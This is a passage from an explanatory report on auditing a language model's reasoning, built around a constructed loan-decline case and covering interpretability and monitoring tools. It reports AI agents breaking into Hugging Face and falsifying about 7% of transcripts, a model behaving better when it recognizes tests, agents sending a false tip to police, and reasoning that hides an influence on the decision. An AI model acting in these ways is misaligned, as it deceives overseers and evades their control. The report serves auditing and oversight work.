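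Omissions were the hardest fault to notice, although here an omission meant a gap in the argument itself, not a failure to mention a hint. Six models that Park and colleagues tested had the same weakness, catching 30% to 68% of omissions but 70% to 94% of contradictions. When the instructions listed the possible faults, detection of omissions rose from 31% to 79% without more false alarms. Instructions aimed at omissions raised it to 90%, but also caused false alarms on half of the sound explanations.

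All three studies used explanations in ordinary language, so they don't show how people respond to attribution graphs or descriptions of activations. People might find these more persuasive because they seem to come from inside the model, or less persuasive because they are harder to read. An audit team could test this by mixing explanations it knows are false, such as ones from a random network, into the ones its reviewers see and counting how many of the false ones they accept.

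## Carrying out an audit of a reasoning path

An audit should start with tests that take little effort and use more demanding ones only for questions that are still open. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) similarly recommend that researchers start with simple methods, such as prompting, probing and reading the written reasoning, and design something more complex only if those fail. An auditor would therefore check the text first, then rerun the model, and then look inside it.

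### A declined loan

The following case is constructed, including all its numbers. A lender uses a language model to recommend whether to approve loans. Its policy is to decline applicants whose monthly debt payments would exceed 40% of their income, or 36% if they have missed a payment in the past year. One applicant earns $5,000 a month, already pays $1,400 on debts and would pay $500 on the new loan. The model recommends declining the loan and gives these steps:

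1. The new total is $1,400 + $500 = $1,900.
2. $1,900 is 38% of $5,000.
3. The credit report shows a missed payment in March.
4. A missed payment in the past year lowers the limit to 36%.
5. 38% is above 36%, so decline.

The credit report shows no missed payments, so step 3 is hallucinated, and the policy allows the loan. The file also contains a note from the branch manager that reads, "I would advise against this one." The note gives no reason, and the policy requires the model to ignore such opinions. The written reasoning doesn't mention the note.

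### Fixing the claim and saving the evidence

The auditor could replace "the reasoning was unsound", which is too vague to test, with three claims: that step 3 is false, that the recommendation depended on step 3, and that something missing from the text also affected the recommendation. They should decide in advance what result would count against each claim, and whether the finding will cover only this recommendation or the lender's whole system. A finding about the whole system would require a random sample of cases.

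The auditor then saves the exact input (including instructions and tool results), the full written reasoning, the model version and the sampling settings. Saving activations takes much more space. At two bytes per number, a model with 80 layers and 8,000 numbers in each activation produces 1.28 megabytes per token, or about 4.2 gigabytes for a file and response totaling 3,300 tokens. Saving the tokens and recomputing the activations later is usually easier, but someone must keep the same model available.

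Investigators may not be able to query the model they are auditing. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that they had about 1,300 transcripts but couldn't query the main model involved, and that OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either. METR also found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and it couldn't rule out having missed better forgeries. An auditor should therefore keep the record somewhere the model can't edit it.

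### Checking the text against the file

A reviewer or a step verifier checks each step against the file, the policy and the arithmetic. Steps 1 and 2 are correct, step 4 matches the policy, and step 5 follows from the steps before it. The credit report contradicts step 3.

The verifier needs the same documents the model had. If it had only the written reasoning, it would probably pass all five steps, because missed payments are common in credit reports. If the model had fetched the report through a tool and nobody had saved the result, the verifier could not decide step 3, because the report could have changed since then.

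This check is enough to show that the recommendation was wrong, and the lender should correct it without waiting for an explanation of the model's behavior. The later stages help the lender find out why the model made the error and what to fix.

### Testing what the recommendation depended on

The auditor next keeps steps 1 and 2, replaces step 3 with "The credit report shows no missed payments", and lets the model continue 100 times. They do the same with the original step 3, then repeat both tests without the manager's note. The replacement uses wording the model has used in other files, because a model may not respond normally to an unnatural edit.

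| Manager's note | Step 3 | Declined, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | As written | 97 |
| Removed | As written | 94 |
| Kept | Corrected | 58 |
| Removed | Corrected | 4 |

When the false step is left in, the model nearly always declines the loan, as the policy would require if the step were true. Correcting the step reduces the number of declines, so the recommendation depends on it. But even after the correction, the model still declines 58 times when the note is present, often after inventing another problem, such as unstable employment.

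The auditor also has the model write its reasoning from the beginning. With the note in the file, the model declines in 81 of 100 runs and invents a missed payment in 60. Without the note, it declines in 6 and invents a missed payment in 2. As a control, the auditor instead removes a harmless remark about when to phone the applicant, and the model still declines in 80 runs. The note therefore affects the recommendation, partly by leading the model to invent a fact that supports declining.

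Editing only the written steps would not have identified the note. Gilbert + Tobin, a law firm, points out in a commentary on Barez and colleagues' paper that tests that omit or paraphrase steps can't find steps the model never wrote. To find an unmentioned influence, the auditor has to change the input. If they remove many items one at a time, a few will seem to matter by chance, so they should check any apparent effect with new runs. They should also remove items in groups, in case either of two items is enough on its own to produce the same recommendation.

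The reruns should look like the lender's normal work. Nanda and colleagues describe tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behavior fell to 0%, apparently because the model had become much better at recognizing tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with recognizing tests from the model's activations, the rate was about 8%. A model that recognized an audit might likewise ignore the manager's note, even though it follows such notes in ordinary use.

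### Screening other cases with a probe

The auditor can check five steps without a probe, but one could help if the lender wants to know how many of its other recommendations contain false steps. Suppose it has 10,000 recommendations with five steps each, and 500 of the 50,000 steps are false. A probe with 80% recall and a 10% false alarm rate would flag 400 false steps and 4,950 correct ones. Only 7.5% of the flagged steps would be false, but reviewers would find 80% of the errors by reading about 11% of the steps. Reading the same number of steps at random would find about 54 errors.

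A flag is a reason to read a step, but it doesn't prove that the step is wrong. A low score doesn't prove that a step is right either, because probes tend to miss errors that rest on strong associations. The lender would also have to measure the probe's accuracy on its own files, since probes often fail on new subjects.

An ordinary program that compares each claimed entry with the credit report would detect invented entries more accurately than a probe, and with less work. A probe is more useful for claims that no database can confirm, such as a statement that an applicant's business plan is unrealistic.

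Training a probe requires labeled steps, which a lender may not have. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested detectors that need no labels. They selected individual neurons in open models by looking at what activated each neuron and what it contributed to the output. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. False reasoning steps may be harder to detect this way, because they can look just like true ones.

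### Tracing one flagged step

If the lender uses an open model, the auditor can try to trace how the model came to write "missed" in step 3. The auditor can quickly form a hypothesis by using a version of Anthropic's Jacobian lens to read the concepts present at that point. The lens averages Jacobians, which are tables of how strongly small changes in one set of numbers affect another, over many positions in a large amount of text. Some positions add a lot of noise to the average, so Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, group similar activations, calculate a separate Jacobian for each group, and learn weights that mostly discard the groups giving poor readings. In their tests, this version, called the J++ lens, revealed the intermediate results used in a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions. They describe the work as preliminary and have released the code.

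Suppose the lens shows concepts related to disapproval just before the model writes "missed". The auditor then makes an attribution graph for that token, and the graph shows more influence from features active on the manager's note than from features active on the credit report. To test the graph, they suppress the note features in the original model and have it finish the sentence 50 times. It invents a missed payment in 6 runs, compared with 30 when they suppress nothing and 29 when they suppress other features that are equally active. This would be good evidence that the note features contributed to the false step.

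If suppressing the features had no effect, the question would remain open, because other parts of the model might have compensated.

The lender could reasonably skip this stage, because removing the note has already shown that the note matters. Tracing is more useful when the auditor can't remove the suspected cause from the input, for example if the model learned a bias against certain occupations in training.

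### Controls and verdicts

The auditor should test the procedure on a mix of steps known to be sound and steps with planted errors. If it flags three of 30 sound steps, its false alarm rate is about 10%, and a reader needs to know that before relying on its results. For a probe, the auditor should also compare the results with those from random networks.

The table lists the verdicts each stage can support. Some are about whether a step is true, and others are about whether the model used that step or whether the reasoning is complete.

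| Stage | Clears | Condemns | Leaves undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the text | The file supports the step, or the inference is valid | The file contradicts the step, or the inference is invalid | The source is missing, or experts disagree |
| Changing a step | The answer changes as the edit implies, so the model used the step | Natural edits have no effect and the model doesn't repair them, so it probably didn't use the step | The model repairs the edit, or another step has the same content |
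| Changing the input | Removing unmentioned items has no effect, so the test found no omission | Removing an unmentioned item changes the answer | There are too few runs to tell |
| Probing | Never | Never | Always, though a flag is a reason to check the step |
| Tracing | An intervention confirms a route that matches the step | An intervention confirms a different route | Error nodes dominate, or the intervention has no effect |
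| Running controls | Never | Never | A random network or harmless edit gives the same result, which cancels the verdict |

### Wording the finding

The auditor could report the loan case as follows: "Step 3 is false, because the credit report shows no missed payments. Correcting it reduced declines from 97 to 58 in 100 runs. Removing the manager's note as well reduced them to 4. The written reasoning does not mention the note."

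It would be too strong to say that the model invented the missed payment in order to please the manager. None of the tests measured a motive. The reruns also show how the model tends to behave, which isn't quite the same as what happened in the original run. If the note never prevents a decline, the share of declines that depended on it is

$$\frac{0.81 - 0.06}{0.81} \approx 0.93.$$

The note was therefore probably necessary for the original decline, but there is about a 7% chance that the model would have declined the loan without it.

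An incorrect account of the cause can lead to the wrong repair. Gilbert + Tobin quotes an example from Barez and colleagues in which a self-driving car's vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign. If engineers read in the written reasoning that there are no obstacles ahead, they will look for the wrong fault. In the loan case, the false step might lead the lender to improve how the model reads credit reports. But the model would probably still decline many of these loans while the manager's notes remained in its input.

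### Access, cost and summaries

The most useful tests in the loan case do not require access to the model's activations. Assuming a file of 3,000 tokens, the model would read about 2.1 million tokens over the seven sets of 100 runs and write at most about 210,000. This is likely to cost much less than the reviewers' time.

| Method | Access needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the text | Full written reasoning and the input | A reviewer's time, or a model call for each trace |
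| Changing the input | Ability to rerun the same model | About 100 runs for each change |
| Changing a step | Ability to edit the reasoning and let the model continue | About 100 runs for each change |
| Scoring links between steps | Word probabilities for supplied text | One pass for each sentence removed |
| Probing | Activations | Labeled steps for training, then very little |
| Describing activations | Activations and a trained describer | About 500 generated tokens per activation |
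| Making an attribution graph | Weights and a trained transcoder | One to two hours of expert time per token, plus interventions |
| Running random-network controls | Architecture and the full analysis code | Repeating the analysis for each random network |

Auditors of open models can sometimes avoid training these tools themselves. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code, along with already trained NLAs for several open models. An outside auditor of a closed model depends on what the provider allows.

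Suppose the lender's provider shows only a summary of the reasoning: "The applicant's debts are too high given their credit history." The auditor can't see that the model cited a missed payment in March, so they have no specific claim to check against the credit report. Even if the summary did mention the payment, the auditor couldn't tell whether the error was in the original reasoning or introduced by the summary. They also couldn't correct step 3 and let the model continue, the test that earlier showed the recommendation depended on that step.

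An outside auditor with only a summary could still remove the manager's note and rerun the model. The number of declines would fall from 81 to six, as it did with full access. The auditor can therefore find some decisive factors that the summary omits, but can't establish whether the model's steps were sound or which ones it used.

### What laboratories and banks do now

Companies already use some of these methods to monitor models in operation. According to OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident, which Henry quotes, OpenAI's current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The system wasn't running at the time. The estimate is OpenAI's own, but it suggests that reading a model's written reasoning can be valuable even when it is an imperfect record.

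Lindsey reports that Anthropic also runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Monitoring is a reasonable use for tools that produce many false statements, because a monitor can flag a case for further checks even if its explanation is wrong.

Both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have moved away from trying to explain whole models. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team now gives more weight to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that investigations of unwanted behavior often depend on what a model was "thinking" or which parts of its input influenced it. Another is that written reasoning may become less informative. Lindsey cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the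 earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

Google DeepMind's team announced a change of direction in December 2025. Nanda and colleagues were disappointed by progress towards completely reverse-engineering models, and found that most existing techniques worked poorly on large models, agents and long written reasoning. They now measure progress by whether a method succeeds at a defined task, such as finding a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model.

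Nanda and colleagues spent much of 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders reconstructed activations, but learned little about whether the tools were useful. Probes based on sparse features mostly didn't work better on unfamiliar data, contrary to their expectations. They still recommend sparse autoencoders for discovering things nobody thought to look for. When researchers already know what they want to detect, Nanda and colleagues think building a dataset for that purpose works better. This applies to an auditor looking for false credit-report entries.

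Banks are also exploring these methods. In *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability*, a Risk.net podcast introduced by Cesa and Cardona Castellanos (2026), two quantitative analysts at Barclays discuss their method for monitoring AI with mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal computation. A bank's interest does not show that such monitoring is accurate, and the *Technical primer* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) warns that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

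### What the law asks for

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems, which include most systems for assessing a person's creditworthiness. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the organization using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

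Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the right to an explanation was due to apply from August 2, 2026. The EU has since postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, and a lender would need legal advice on whether that also delays this right.

The article doesn't mention written reasoning or activations, and it doesn't require this kind of audit. But a lender that just copied the model's five steps into a letter would give the applicant a false reason and leave out the manager's note. Such a letter probably wouldn't be a meaningful explanation of the decision.

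Some US state laws require AI developers to report safety incidents. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that these laws don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. A developer could therefore report an incident without having kept the transcripts or the model that an investigator would need.

*Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) argues that AI that people can't monitor undermines accountability, and that advances in capability must not make AI harder to scrutinize. It begins with the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents, including one in which Anthropic agents sent a false tip to a real police department. The argument also applies to less dramatic cases like the loan. If the lender's next model made recommendations without writing any steps, the auditor could still discover the effect of the manager's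 note by removing it, but would have no mention of a missed payment to check against the credit report.
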